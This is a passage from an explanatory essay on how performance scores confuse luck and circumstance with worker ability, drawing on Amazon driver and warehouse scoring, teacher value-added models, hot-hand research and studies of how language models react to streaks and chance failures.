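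Here the video shows the circumstance, but the count ignores it. The formula could give the driver a few seconds to drop back and count an event only if the van is still too close. Automotive Fleet's *LightMetrics Launches Cloud AI Layer to Reduce False Driver Safety Alerts* describes a commercial product that filters dashcam alerts before managers see them, but it is a vendor's announcement and doesn't show how well the product works.

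Drivers also complain of measurement errors, saying the cameras mistake yield signs for stop signs and record a glance at a side mirror as distraction. Amazon replied that staff manually review every event that a delivery company appeals, and that accidents had fallen by 48% since it installed the cameras. Drivers and the company owner said appeals were usually futile. Nobody outside Amazon appears to have tested either account, and both may be partly true, since cameras can make a fleet safer on average and still lead to individual drivers being wrongly blamed.

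Call centres have a similar problem when software rates a call by the emotion in it. A customer who has just lost money to a fraudster sounds angry before the handler says anything. The phone system usually records which line the call came in on, so an employer could compare each handler only with others on the same line. It could also score how much the caller's mood changes from the first minute to the last, but this would favour the complaints line unless the employer adjusted further, because furious callers have more room to calm down than content ones.

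Accents are harder to classify because an accent is a lasting trait of the worker but does not measure how well they do the job. If software trained mostly on other voices mishears a handler's "thank you", the relevant circumstance is poor equipment, but the record does not show the error. To find such errors, the employer would have to compare a sample of recordings with their transcripts, separately for handlers with different accents. A lawyer at EPIC has warned that friendliness scores may penalise accents. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the Deliveroo ruling because it describes a risk and not a documented case.

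### Credit for work done with AI tools

Workers' own use of AI is a newer obstacle to attribution. Two analysts can hand in equally polished reports even though one framed the problem and caught the mistakes while the other forwarded a chatbot's first draft. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) covers a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, 63% of whom said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. The survey was commissioned by monday.com, which sells work management software. Its regional head, Chris Jordan, recommends keeping a record of who made the key decisions and what AI contributed. That advice suits the company's commercial interests, but it is sensible because these circumstances usually go unrecorded.

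Even a complete record would not settle how to divide the credit. In the simple model of a result, the tool is equipment and therefore a circumstance, while skill in using it is part of disposition. But their effects don't add up. Suppose a reviewer would give 50 points to a report the analyst wrote alone, 60 to one the tool wrote alone and 90 to one they produced together. The analyst adds 30 points to what the tool could do, and the tool adds 40 to what the analyst could do, which accounts for 70 of the 90 points. Either could have earned the remaining 20 alone, so the numbers don't show who deserves them. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing joint gains, splits them equally, giving the analyst 40 points and the tool 50. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't measure who did what.

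Employers can often avoid this problem because they mainly want to compare workers. If every analyst has the same tool and similar assignments, and one analyst's reports average 90 while the others' average 80, the tool cannot explain the difference. The comparison becomes unreliable when some people have better tools than others.

It also breaks down when employers count AI use as merit. In the Singapore survey, 87% of the managers had already changed how they evaluate staff. Of these, 75% reward how often someone uses AI, while 63% give more weight to critical thinking. Help from a tool is a reason to look more closely at what the worker contributed, but these employers reward the use itself. They may have good reasons to encourage people to try AI, but frequent use is poor evidence of good work. Scoring AI use would also count against anyone on leave, which is what the Meta plaintiffs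 allege.

In Hudspeth's experiment, managers who had read that AI was reliable expected more from an employee who used it. When the work succeeded, they rated the employee well regardless of how they divided the credit between the employee and the AI. Hudspeth suspects that this division may matter later, if an employee with a good review is denied a promotion because the manager privately thinks the AI did the work. The experiment ended with the evaluation, so it did not test this.

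### Reasons for leaving circumstances out

People neglect circumstances too, as the admissions staff did with lenient grading. Hudspeth cites work by Bol and Smith (2011) on how supervisors adjust ratings when something outside an employee's control has hurt the results. Supervisors do sometimes make these adjustments, but one who adjusts only for bad luck will overrate employees who had good luck.

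Supervisors have the advantage of being able to ask. A manager who knows nothing about the van can find out in a minute why the driver braked, but this helps only if the manager is willing to doubt the score. An Amazon driver in Oklahoma told Vice that each event brought an angry phone call, and that the company would not consider an appeal without clear evidence.

Another reply is that workers will game any adjustment. If a company disregards absences for illness, more people may report that they are ill. The Bologna judge objected that riders could not justify an absence even with proof, which suggests that a platform could excuse the absences riders can document. But the platform would then have to collect medical information and learn who had gone on strike, and some riders might rather lose a few points than share that information.

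Workers also have reason to game scores that aren't adjusted for circumstances. Some Amazon drivers told Vice that they covered the cameras with stickers. Others stopped twice at stop signs, once for the camera and again where they could see the road. Amazon reported a 77% fall in stop sign and signal violations, but drivers may have avoided false alarms by driving less safely, according to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Employers can give workers less to manipulate by using past results to estimate the effect of circumstances statistically, as some school systems do for teachers.

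A third difficulty is that workers partly choose their circumstances. A salesperson may have earned a rich territory by selling well in a poor one. If the best salespeople tend to get the best territories, an employer that compares average sales across territories will overestimate how much the territory matters. Subtracting that estimate from the best salespeople's results also removes some of the credit for their ability. Some Deliveroo riders can choose whether to work on a Friday evening, but a parent without childcare has less choice, and the availability record looks the same when either is absent.

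### Judging people only on what they control

A common proposal for fairness is to judge people only on what they control. This rule handles the van and the highway merge well, but the Deliveroo strikers are a harder case. A rider who joins a strike has complete control over the absence, and Deliveroo argued that riders could cancel a booking before the session started without harming their scores. The rule would seem to make it fair to mark the strikers down.

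The judge found that late cancellations could in fact lower a score. Striking riders who cancelled early enough to avoid this would have given the platform time to replace them, and the strike would have had no effect. The Italian constitution guarantees the right to strike. An employer therefore may not hold some absences against workers, even when the workers fully control them.

The rule also excludes too much. Nobody fully controls their own ability, yet most people accept that an employer may pay a fast and accurate worker more than a slow one. An employer that took the rule literally would have to pay for effort alone, which is much harder to observe than output.

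Whether someone had control over a result is also a poor guide to what it shows about them. A rider who strikes on two Saturdays but keeps every other booking is dependable, so treating the lower score as a sign of unreliability would be an attribution error, even though the rider chose both absences. Deliveroo could have checked its records to see whether strikers later missed ordinary shifts more often than other riders. Whether it may penalise riders for striking is a legal and moral question, and the answer doesn't depend on how often they miss other shifts.

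## What teacher value-added scores show about adjustment

Amazon could excuse individual events, such as a lane change, that lowered a driver's score. American school systems have tried a more ambitious adjustment for teachers. They estimate how much of a class's test results comes from the pupils' earlier attainment and background, subtract that, and attribute the rest to the teacher. Economists call this formula a value-added model.

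Few jobs besides teaching have such a long public record of scores that try to adjust for workers' circumstances. The economists Eric Hanushek and Richard Murnane pioneered the method in the 1970s, and the models are fairly ordinary statistics. But the same problem of separating performance from circumstances arises in AI scoring, and researchers have been able to test the teacher models in ways that commercial scoring products rarely allow.

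Value-added scores have been used in decisions about teachers' pay and retention, according to Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) reports that 36 of the 46 states with new teacher evaluation systems used value-added or similar measures in the 2015–16 school year. New York newspapers published individual teachers' scores, and teachers in Houston and New York went to court over theirs.

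### How the adjustment works

The basic model fits an equation like this one to the records of thousands of pupils:

this year's score = *α* × last year's score + *β* × pupil's characteristics + *u* + *e*

Here *α* is how strongly last year's score carries over into this year's, and *β* is the weight of each characteristic, such as poverty, disability or still learning English. The teacher's effect, *u*, is the same for everyone in the class, and *e* is whatever remains for the individual pupil, such as the effect of a headache on the day of the test.

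Suppose we measure scores in points above or below the district average. We fit the model and estimate that *α* is 0.7 and that pupils learning English score 3 points lower than others with the same past results.

| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Class average last year | +10 | −10 |
| Share of class learning English | none | half |
| Expected average this year | 0.7 × 10 = +7 | 0.7 × (−10) − 0.5 × 3 = −8.5 |
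| Actual average this year | +9 | −4.5 |
| Value added | +2 | +4 |

A principal who looked only at this year's averages would put Teacher A 13.5 points ahead. The model puts Teacher B 2 points ahead.

In the simple model of a result, past scores and characteristics stand in for circumstances, *e* is chance, and *u* is meant to be disposition. But *u* also includes anything else that affected the whole class. A dog barking outside during the test lowers every pupil's score, and the equation attributes the drop to the teacher. A class that is harder to teach than its records suggest has the same effect. The two problems need different remedies, because the dog will probably be gone next year, while the school may give the same teacher difficult pupils every year.

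### Chance in a single class

*What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance* (Schochet and Chiang, 2013) estimates how often chance alone would lead to a wrong verdict on an upper elementary teacher. When a school system compares a teacher with the average, the error rate is about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three. An error means either singling out a teacher who is really average or missing one who is not. Across all teachers, false positive and false negative rates are lower, about 20% with one year and 10% with three.

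A teacher's score also varies a lot from year to year. Studies that Bitler and colleagues reviewed found correlations between one year's score and the next of 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 would mean that teachers kept exactly the same relative positions. The Shanker Institute's *Reign Of Error* credits the New York newspapers for printing margins of error. But they also printed the city's labels, from "low" to "high", which did not show that uncertainty.

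The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the group average in proportion to its unreliability. The model multiplies each teacher's result by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = variance between teachers ÷ (variance between teachers + variance between pupils ÷ number of pupils)

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose it is 4 for teachers' true effects and 100 for pupils. In a class of 25, the pupils contribute 100 ÷ 25 = 4 to the variance of the class average. The weight is therefore 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 0.5, and Teacher B's +4 becomes +2.

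If events that affect a whole class, like the barking dog, also have a variance of 4, class averages have a variance of 12, of which teachers account for only 4. The right weight is then a third, and Teacher B should get +1.3. But a model that distinguishes only between teachers and pupils attributes those events to the teacher. It uses a weight of 8 ÷ 12 and gives Teacher B +2.7, twice the right amount.

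To separate the teacher's effect from the dog's, the model needs data on several classes taught by the same person. If Teacher B is good, B's next class should do well too. This is Kelley's question of whether a result recurs, and a model can be used to test it by measuring how strongly a teacher's results correlate from one year to the next.

### Teachers who seemed to make pupils taller

Bitler and colleagues checked how much this matters with a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. They ran value-added models on the height, instead of the test scores, of more than 360,000 New York City pupils in fourth and fifth grade (roughly ages 9 to 11). The models adjusted for the previous year's height just as they would for the previous year's maths score.

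Standard value-added models show apparent teacher effects on pupils' height, which teachers cannot influence. Fourth-grade teachers one standard deviation above average, which is better than about five in six of their colleagues, appeared to add about two-thirds of an inch. That is 0.22 standard deviations of pupil height, about three-quarters of the estimated effect on maths scores, which was 0.29. The estimate for English was 0.26.

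Small class sizes explain part of the apparent effect on height. When the researchers reshuffled pupils among teachers at random 499 times, an effect of only about 0.05 remained. Sorting explains little of the rest. More than 60% of schools grouped pupils into classes by past maths results, while only about 10% seemed to group them by height. Teachers whose pupils had grown unusually fast one year were no more likely to have fast-growing pupils the next.

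That leaves something that affected a whole class for one year. Careless measurement is an obvious possibility, because school staff took the heights, and a class measured in its shoes would appear to have grown more than it had. But it is probably not the full explanation, because the same pattern appeared in a national sample of younger children measured by trained assessors.

When Bitler and colleagues switched to models that separate lasting teacher effects from class-level events, the effect on height disappeared. The effects on maths and English fell from 0.21–0.34 to 0.09–0.20. Teachers therefore seem to affect test scores, but by less than the standard models estimate. Some of the effect that the stricter models remove may be real, since they treat changes in a teacher's performance as noise, even when a teacher has a bad year through illness or improves after training.

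School systems rarely use the stricter models because those models need several years of classes for each teacher, and administrators want to know how a teacher did this year. An employer that reviews staff annually also wants a result for the current year, but with only one year of data, it is hardest to tell whether a good or bad result reflects the worker or chance.

### Which pupils a teacher gets

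Collecting more years of data doesn't help if a school keeps giving the same teacher unusual pupils. Rothstein (2008) tested for this with another placebo in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*. A fifth-grade teacher cannot influence what pupils learned in fourth grade, so a sound model should show no such effect. In North Carolina data, three widely used kinds of value-added model estimated large "effects" of fifth-grade teachers on fourth-grade gains.

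Schools don't assign pupils to teachers at random. A principal might place children who had a bad fourth-grade year with a particularly patient fifth-grade teacher. If a value-added model is used to estimate her effect on their fourth-grade results, it will show that she lowered them, even though she hadn't taught the children yet. When the model estimates her effect on their fifth-grade results, it may give her credit for their recovery, although many would have recovered anyway because their bad year was partly bad luck.

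The test is evidence that schools sort pupils in ways the models miss, but it doesn't measure how much this distorts a teacher's score. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, went further than the test allows when it concluded that the scores must reflect "factors other than teachers' actual effectiveness". Bitler and colleagues cite later papers that question whether the test is robust.

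### Evidence from teachers who move

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, tried to measure the distortion. They used two decades of test records for more than 2.5 million New York City pupils and linked most of the pupils to their parents' tax records.

One test of a value-added model is whether a teacher's score predicts how well randomly chosen pupils would do with that teacher. Suppose the model rates one teacher 1 point higher than another. If the higher-rated teacher would raise a random class's scores by 1 point more, the prediction is unbiased. If the real difference is 0.9 points, the model has a forecast bias of 10%.

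New York didn't assign pupils to teachers at random, so the researchers looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade teachers, and an average teacher replaces one whom the model rates 3 points above average. The grade's average rating falls by 1 point, so if the ratings are right, the next year's fourth-graders should score 1 point lower on average than the previous year's. If the departing teacher was rated highly only because she got the easiest pupils, the school would still have similar pupils after she left, and the grade's average score would barely change.

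The scores changed almost exactly as predicted. The estimated forecast bias was 2.6%, and the data were consistent with anything from zero to 9.1%. Kane and Staiger had found similar evidence in Los Angeles, where they randomly assigned teachers to classrooms within schools. Value-added scores from ordinary years generally predicted the results without bias.

The researchers also tried removing parts of the adjustment. A model that controlled only for pupils' own past scores had a forecast bias of about 5%, while models without past scores had a bias of more than 40%. Parents' income and other details from the tax records added almost nothing once past scores were in the model, even though richer parents' children did get slightly better teachers on average. Here, one good measure of the starting point removed most of the bias, so employers may not need more data about everything to produce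 a fairer score.

### The dispute over the moves

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got the same result. He then ran a placebo test of the method. If teachers' moves are as good as random, a highly rated teacher's arrival should be unrelated to her new pupils' scores from the year before. But for each point by which the average teacher rating rose, pupils' scores from the previous year were 0.14 points higher, so some of the improvement that seemed to come from new teachers may have come from better-prepared pupils. After adjusting for this and including classrooms that the original analysis had left out, Rothstein estimated the forecast bias at about 15%.

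In their reply, also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argue that the placebo test is flawed. A teacher's rating comes from past test scores, so the same scores can appear on both sides of the comparison. Suppose a teacher has a lucky fourth-grade class and moves up to fifth grade with them. Their luck raises both her rating and their own past scores, even without any sorting. When the researchers left out teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before, the connection in New York fell from 0.17 to a statistically insignificant 0.05. They also found a connection in simulated data where teachers' moves were random. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014) replicated both sides' findings in Los Angeles and reached the same view in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*.

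This seems a convincing answer to the placebo test, but it does not explain another of Rothstein's findings. Teachers' moves in North Carolina were associated with changes in pupils' family poverty and ethnicity, which luck in a test cannot cause. Chetty and colleagues reply that adjusting for these changes makes a difference of only 3.5 percentage points, and that they found no such pattern with parents' income in New York.

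The other disagreement is about teachers with too little history to have a rating, who made up 16% of the teacher records in New York. Chetty and colleagues left them out, and Rothstein filled in estimates for them. Each side says the other's choice distorts the result. In schools where no ratings were missing, all three studies found no sign of bias, but Rothstein considers those estimates too imprecise to settle the question.

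Both sides have taken part in litigation over teachers. Chetty was an expert witness in *Vergara v. California*, a case about teachers' job protections, and Rothstein testified for the defence. The Houston school district later retained Friedman as an expert witness when its teachers' union sued it.

### Right on average and wrong for individuals

The two sides' estimates are fairly close. Rothstein's preferred figure implies that, on average, about 85% of a difference in ratings reflects teachers' real effect on their pupils' scores, and Chetty and colleagues put it at about 96%. Either figure is high enough to conclude that a group of highly rated teachers will usually teach better than a group of low-rated ones.

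Ratings of individual teachers may need to meet a higher standard than being right on average. For example, ten teachers could all have a rating of +2 when five deserve +3 and five deserve +1. The first five keep getting pupils who are harder to teach than their records suggest, and the other five keep getting easier ones. The forecast bias is zero because the rating is right on average, but the rating is wrong for all ten teachers. More years of data won't correct it as long as the school assigns pupils in the same way.

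Rothstein estimated how much this could matter if a district acted on the lowest tenth of ratings. Under fairly mild assumptions, more than a quarter of the teachers in that group would not truly belong there, even if chance played no part. With chance included and three years of typical data, the share is nearly half. Many of these teachers might still be below average, just outside the true bottom tenth, but a rule that dismissed everyone rated in the bottom tenth would dismiss them too.

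Chetty and colleagues do not accept Rothstein's figures, which rest on assumptions about how sorting relates to ability. But they agree that their own method cannot measure errors for individual teachers, and that these errors could be larger than Rothstein suggests. After a decade of argument, researchers can tell a district with fair confidence whether the ratings contain useful information, but they are much less able to tell a teacher whether her own rating is right.

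### What other jobs lack

The teacher models succeed because they have unusually good data. Pupils take a comparable test every year, so there is a measure of each class's starting point. A bank may know which line a customer rang, but it has no measure of how angry the customer would have been with an average handler. A delivery company that records routes and times can do better, because it can compare a driver with others on the same route at the same hour.

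Adjustment also works better for teachers because someone else usually produced the starting point. A fifth-grade teacher's pupils, for example, got their fourth-grade scores with a different teacher. But a salesperson who has held a territory for six years produced last year's sales herself, so adjusting for them would remove much of the credit she deserves. In the experiment by Swift and colleagues, the executives judging airport managers did not have this problem because they could see each airport's record from before the manager arrived.

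The number of observations matters too. A New York elementary class had about 20 pupils, and one year of results was still too little to judge a teacher reliably. A salesperson who closes ten large deals a year, or an engineer who finishes two projects, provides much less evidence. A call handler provides far more, but a single banking outage can affect a whole month of calls, much as one disruption can affect a whole class.

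Chetty and colleagues suggest that employers in other professions could use staff moves to check their own scores. When a highly rated driver transfers between a pizza chain's stores, for example, the chain could check whether both stores' averages change as her score predicts. It would need many such moves, and the drivers who transfer would have to be reasonably typical. Teachers could be easier to study than workers whose pay depends heavily on a score, because those workers have more reason to influence the data. Rothstein warns that teachers who know how the model works may try to change which pupils they get. Salespeople already compete for accounts, and a formula that gives extra credit for difficult ones would change which accounts they want.

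## When a streak says something about a worker

Teachers are rated once a year, but many workers are scored every month or every shift, and managers notice when the same person is repeatedly at the bottom. A streak is an unbroken run of good or bad results. Most people accept that one bad month can be bad luck, but six in a row seem to reveal something lasting about the worker. If such streaks don't, a system that reacts to them is reading too much into a few results, as described in the third premise.

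### How often chance produces a run

Suppose 1,000 equally good salespeople each have an even chance of missing their target every month, and one month has no effect on the next. The chance that a particular salesperson misses every month from January to June is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. A run of six can also start in any month from February to July. For that, the salesperson has to hit the target in the month before and then miss six times, which has a chance of 1 in 128. Adding up the seven possible starts gives:

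1/64 + 6 × 1/128 = 1/16

So about 62 of the 1,000 will miss their target six months in a row during the year, and about 62 others will hit it six months in a row. In a team of 20, there is a 72% chance that at least one person will miss six in a row, even though all 20 are equally good.

Rules based on rank behave similarly. Suppose an employer flags anyone who spends three consecutive weeks in the bottom tenth, and the weekly ranking is pure chance. The chance that a run starts in a given week is 0.0009, because the worker must be outside the bottom tenth the week before (0.9) and then in it for three weeks (0.1³). This applies to 49 starting weeks in a year. The first week has no week before it, so its chance is 0.001.

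0.001 + 49 × 0.0009 = 0.0451

That makes about 45 runs per 1,000 workers. A few workers have two runs, so the rule flags about 44 people.

### Rules that count bad periods

Amazon's warehouses reportedly penalise workers who rank low, with warnings that add up even when the bad weeks are not consecutive. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon's Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* reports that workers in the bottom 5% are eligible for a written warning. The third warning is final, and dismissal can follow. The *amz alphabetical glossary*, compiled by the American workers' advocacy group United for Respect, puts the threshold at the lowest 3%, 5% or 10% of workers who miss their rate, depending on the warehouse.

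A rule that counts warnings over a whole year flags many more workers by chance than one that requires consecutive warnings. In a year of weekly lists, a worker whose rank is pure luck will land in the bottom 5% an average of 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 times, so three appearances are common but three in a row are rare.

| Rule | Equally good workers it catches in a year, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Six straight months below a target with even odds | 62 |
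| Three straight weeks in the bottom 10% | 44 |
| Three straight weeks in the bottom 5% | 6 |
| Any three weeks in the bottom 5% | 485 |

The last figure would apply to Amazon only if a warehouse made the list every week, warned everyone on it and never let a warning lapse. With a monthly list, the figure falls to about 20. The effect of such a rule depends heavily on details like these, which workers may never see.

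A good run doesn't necessarily protect a worker either. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes a worker in New Jersey who had beaten expectations for weeks. In October 2017 his rate dipped to 164 items an hour, below a target of about 175, and management warned him he could lose his job if he didn't improve.

### What the order of results adds

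Missing a sales target six months in a row is some evidence of a weaker salesperson. Someone who misses the target in 70% of months has a 33% chance of such a run within a year, about five times the chance for a colleague who misses in half of months. But weaker salespeople also miss more months in total, so the run may give the employer no information beyond the total.

Take two salespeople who each miss six months out of twelve. One misses January to June, and the other's misses are scattered through the year. If each has a constant chance *p* of missing, the probability of either record is the same:

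*p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)⁶

The two records are therefore equally good evidence about *p*, and the order of the misses does not matter. Yet a rule triggered by six straight misses would flag only the first salesperson.

The order of a worker's results matters only if the chance of missing a target changes during the year. Because a worker's disposition is stable, a streak that is more informative than the total is evidence that something else changed. Such a streak is a poor guide to lasting ability, but it may be a good reason to ask what happened. The employer first has to know whether the results cluster more than a constant chance would produce, a question researchers have studied most closely in basketball.

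### The hot hand

Many basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief against shooting records and in an experiment with 26 shooters. They found no convincing evidence for it and called it "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that people see streaks in random sequences, so watching more basketball does not correct the belief. Their conclusion remained the accepted view for about thirty years.

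Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the method of the 1985 analysis, which calculated each player's success rate on shots taken right after a run of hits. For a player with a constant 50% chance of making each shot, the expected rate is below 50%, though 50% seems the obvious answer.

We can see why with three flips of a fair coin. For each of the eight possible sequences, we take only the flips that come right after a head and calculate what share of them are heads.

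| Sequence | Flips right after a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Six sequences have at least one such flip, and the average of their shares is 2.5 ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The average is lower because each sequence counts equally, so the two heads in HHH count no more than the single tail in HTT.

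The bias grows with the length of the run. For a 50% shooter who takes 100 shots, the expected share of hits after five straight hits is only 35%. A player who made half of the shots after such runs would therefore be doing much better than chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the 1985 data showed significant and fairly large streaks in shooting. The correction also reversed the findings of two replications of the experiment.

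An employer can easily repeat the original mistake. Suppose a company has a year of monthly results for each salesperson, calculates how often each one's misses are followed by another miss, and averages the results across the sales force. By Miller and Sanjurjo's logic, salespeople with a constant 50% chance of a miss each month would average about 45%. An analyst who expected 50% might conclude that bad months make good ones more likely, or overlook real streaks.

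### What the basketball data can settle

Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, avoided the bias by shuffling the order of each shooter's hits and misses many times and checking how often a shuffled sequence looked as streaky as the real one. The comparison is fair because the shuffled sequences have the same bias as the real one. Of the 26 shooters from 1985, only Shooter 109 was clearly streaky after they corrected for testing so many people. This shooter made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 out of 18.

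That doesn't show that the other 25 had no hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano calculated that the four controlled shooting experiments they studied were too small to detect streakiness of a realistic size. They also separate three questions that people tend to confuse: whether streaks exist, how large and common they are, and whether people exaggerate them. Streaks do exist, at least for one shooter. The other two questions remain open, and Miller and Sanjurjo accept that people's belief in the hot hand may be too strong.

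Games provide more data but less control. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) describes a study by Jeremy Arkes of a full season of NBA free throws. After accounting for differences in shooting ability, Arkes found that making one free throw raised a player's chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. *Do NHL goalies get hot in the playoffs?* (2021) summarises other research on whether opponents' adjustments weaken a hot hand. If defenders guard an in-form player more closely, a real improvement may not show up in the results.

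A salesperson's streak may be real, but a year of monthly results gives only twelve observations per person. A basketball experiment with about a hundred shots per player was too small to detect streaks reliably. An employer can test for streaks across a whole workforce by comparing the actual results with versions in which each person's months are shuffled, but it will rarely have enough data to show that one person's streak is real.

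### Real streaks at work

Real streaks are probably more common at work than in a shooting experiment, because conditions at work change all the time, while those in the experiment stay nearly the same from one shot to the next. A new salesperson may miss every target for six months and hit every one afterwards because she has learned the job. A call handler with a bad back may perform poorly in spring and recover by summer. If a territory loses its biggest customer in March, whoever covers it will miss targets until someone lowers them.

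Only the first of these streaks reflects the worker's ability, and it would mislead an employer who used the early months to judge how well she sells now. The call handler's streak comes from an illness, and the third comes from a customer's decision.

Streak rules also flag many more people when circumstances persist. Suppose the same 1,000 equally good workers face conditions, such as a bad route, that tend to last for a few weeks. A worker in the bottom tenth this week now has a 30% chance of being there next week, compared with 10% if only luck were involved. The rule about three straight weeks then flags about 280 people in a year, up from 44. One bad week does predict another here, but none of the 280 is a worse worker than the rest.

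A statistical test can show that results cluster but can't identify the cause. To do that, the employer has to find out when the streak began, what else changed then, and whether colleagues in the same conditions had one too. If it can't answer those questions, the worker's total over a longer period is a safer basis for judgment than the streak.

### Expecting a reversal

The opposite mistake is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. A manager makes this mistake by thinking a salesperson is "due" a good month after five bad ones. If her chance of hitting the target is 50% each month and her months are independent, it is still 50% in the sixth month.

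A manager can reasonably expect a usually good salesperson to recover from three very bad months, because her earlier results are evidence too. Statisticians formalise this through shrinkage. A manager who commits the gambler's fallacy expects the salesperson's next months to be better than usual, to make up for the bad ones.

The two mistakes seem to have the same origin. Ritzwoller and Romano explain that people expect even a short sequence to look like the process that produced it. People think a fair coin should switch sides often, so they find HTTTTTTT less random than TTHTHHTH, although each has a 1 in 256 chance of coming up in eight flips. Someone with this expectation will think an ordinary run of bad months is too long to be luck and start looking for a cause.

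### Language models and runs of results

A manager may give a language model a table of monthly results and ask it to draft a review, so it matters whether the model can recognise luck. Early models made opposite mistakes with random and real data. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate coin flips and found that the models avoided long runs, as people do. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that ChatGPT's forecasts relied even more on the latest returns than people's did. These models are now several generations old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

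Later tests of older or smaller models gave mixed results. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models overestimated the persistence in a series of numbers, while larger ones from the same families were close to right. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and asked for the chance of heads on the next flip. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, and the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

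Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested a case closer to a sales chart. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B 40 past values of a series and asked it to forecast the next ones, updating its forecast as new values came in. Some series were pure chance around a fixed average, and in others each value carried over partly or fully into the next. The model overreacted to new values in every case, and most strongly when the series was pure chance. In those series, for each point the model raised its forecast, the actual value fell short of the forecast by an average of 0.46 points. After the model was trained on about 30,000 examples of correct forecasts, its overreaction was no longer statistically significant.

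The best evidence on current models comes from *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, October 2026), an experiment on how 11 models respond to a single piece of bad luck. The models chose between two software tools with long track records, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. In the key condition, an agent had sensibly picked the better tool, but the tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run, and then a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record and picked a tool for the next run.

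The models picked the worse tool in 11.6% of runs when shown the lesson from the unlucky failure, compared with 0.4% when shown an irrelevant note instead. The lesson contained no new evidence, since the models could already see the record and the failure. A lesson from a lucky success of the worse tool barely changed their choices. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never picked the worse tool after the unlucky failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39% of the time.

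The effect was much larger when the record didn't state that failures were independent. In that case, switching tools is less clearly a mistake, because a recent failure could be a sign of a continuing fault. Workers' records rarely indicate whether a bad month was an isolated event. The experiment is only indirect evidence about performance reviews, because it involved tools rather than people and one failure rather than a run. But a review file works in a similar way when a note about one bad month stays in it and influences whoever writes the next review.

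Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the instructions for writing the lesson. Telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand cut the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after success and failure, and inviting the model to say if nothing needed to change, cut it to 3.1%. An employer could put similar wording into the instructions for a tool that drafts reviews, but it would need to test the result on its own model, since neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4, one of the 11 models.

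## Base rates, small samples and rankings

Besides reading too much into streaks, an employer can read too much into a single quarter's score by ignoring what is typical of the workforce. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, which Shavit (2026) describes in *Two base rates, two weights* as giving new evidence too much weight and the prior probability too little.

The best-known demonstration of base-rate neglect is the cab problem, which Maya Bar-Hillel studied in 1980. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a witness who gets colours right 80% of the time reports that a blue cab caused an accident. Many people put the chance that it was blue at 80%. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 blue (80% of 15) and wrongly call 17 blue (20% of 85), so the chance is 12 in 29, or 41%.

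Psychologists disagree about how general base-rate neglect is, and Shavit notes that the demonstrations usually involve rare outcomes. Software does not have to make the same error. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), GPT-4o came slightly closer than people to the ideal answers. A scoring system neglects the base rate mainly when its designers leave it out.

### Estimating one worker's performance

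Suppose the average score in a company is 60, one worker scores 90, and the reliability of the scores is 0.5. The people who score 90 include excellent workers who had an ordinary year and good workers who had a lucky one. Good workers are more common than excellent ones, so the best estimate of this worker's lasting performance is below 90:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

60 + 0.5 × (90 − 60) = 75

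The formula follows from splitting each score into a lasting part and luck. The best straight-line prediction of the lasting part from the score has a slope equal to the covariance of the two (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the scores. Because luck is unrelated to the lasting part, this covariance equals the variance of the lasting part. The slope is therefore the lasting part's share of the variance in scores, which is the definition of reliability. Statisticians shrink teachers' scores in the same way. An employer who treats the 90 as the worker's true level in effect assumes a reliability of 1.

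The estimate of 75 is also uncertain. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 and follow a bell curve, the worker's true level probably lies between 60 and 90. So the worker could be average or as good as the score indicates.

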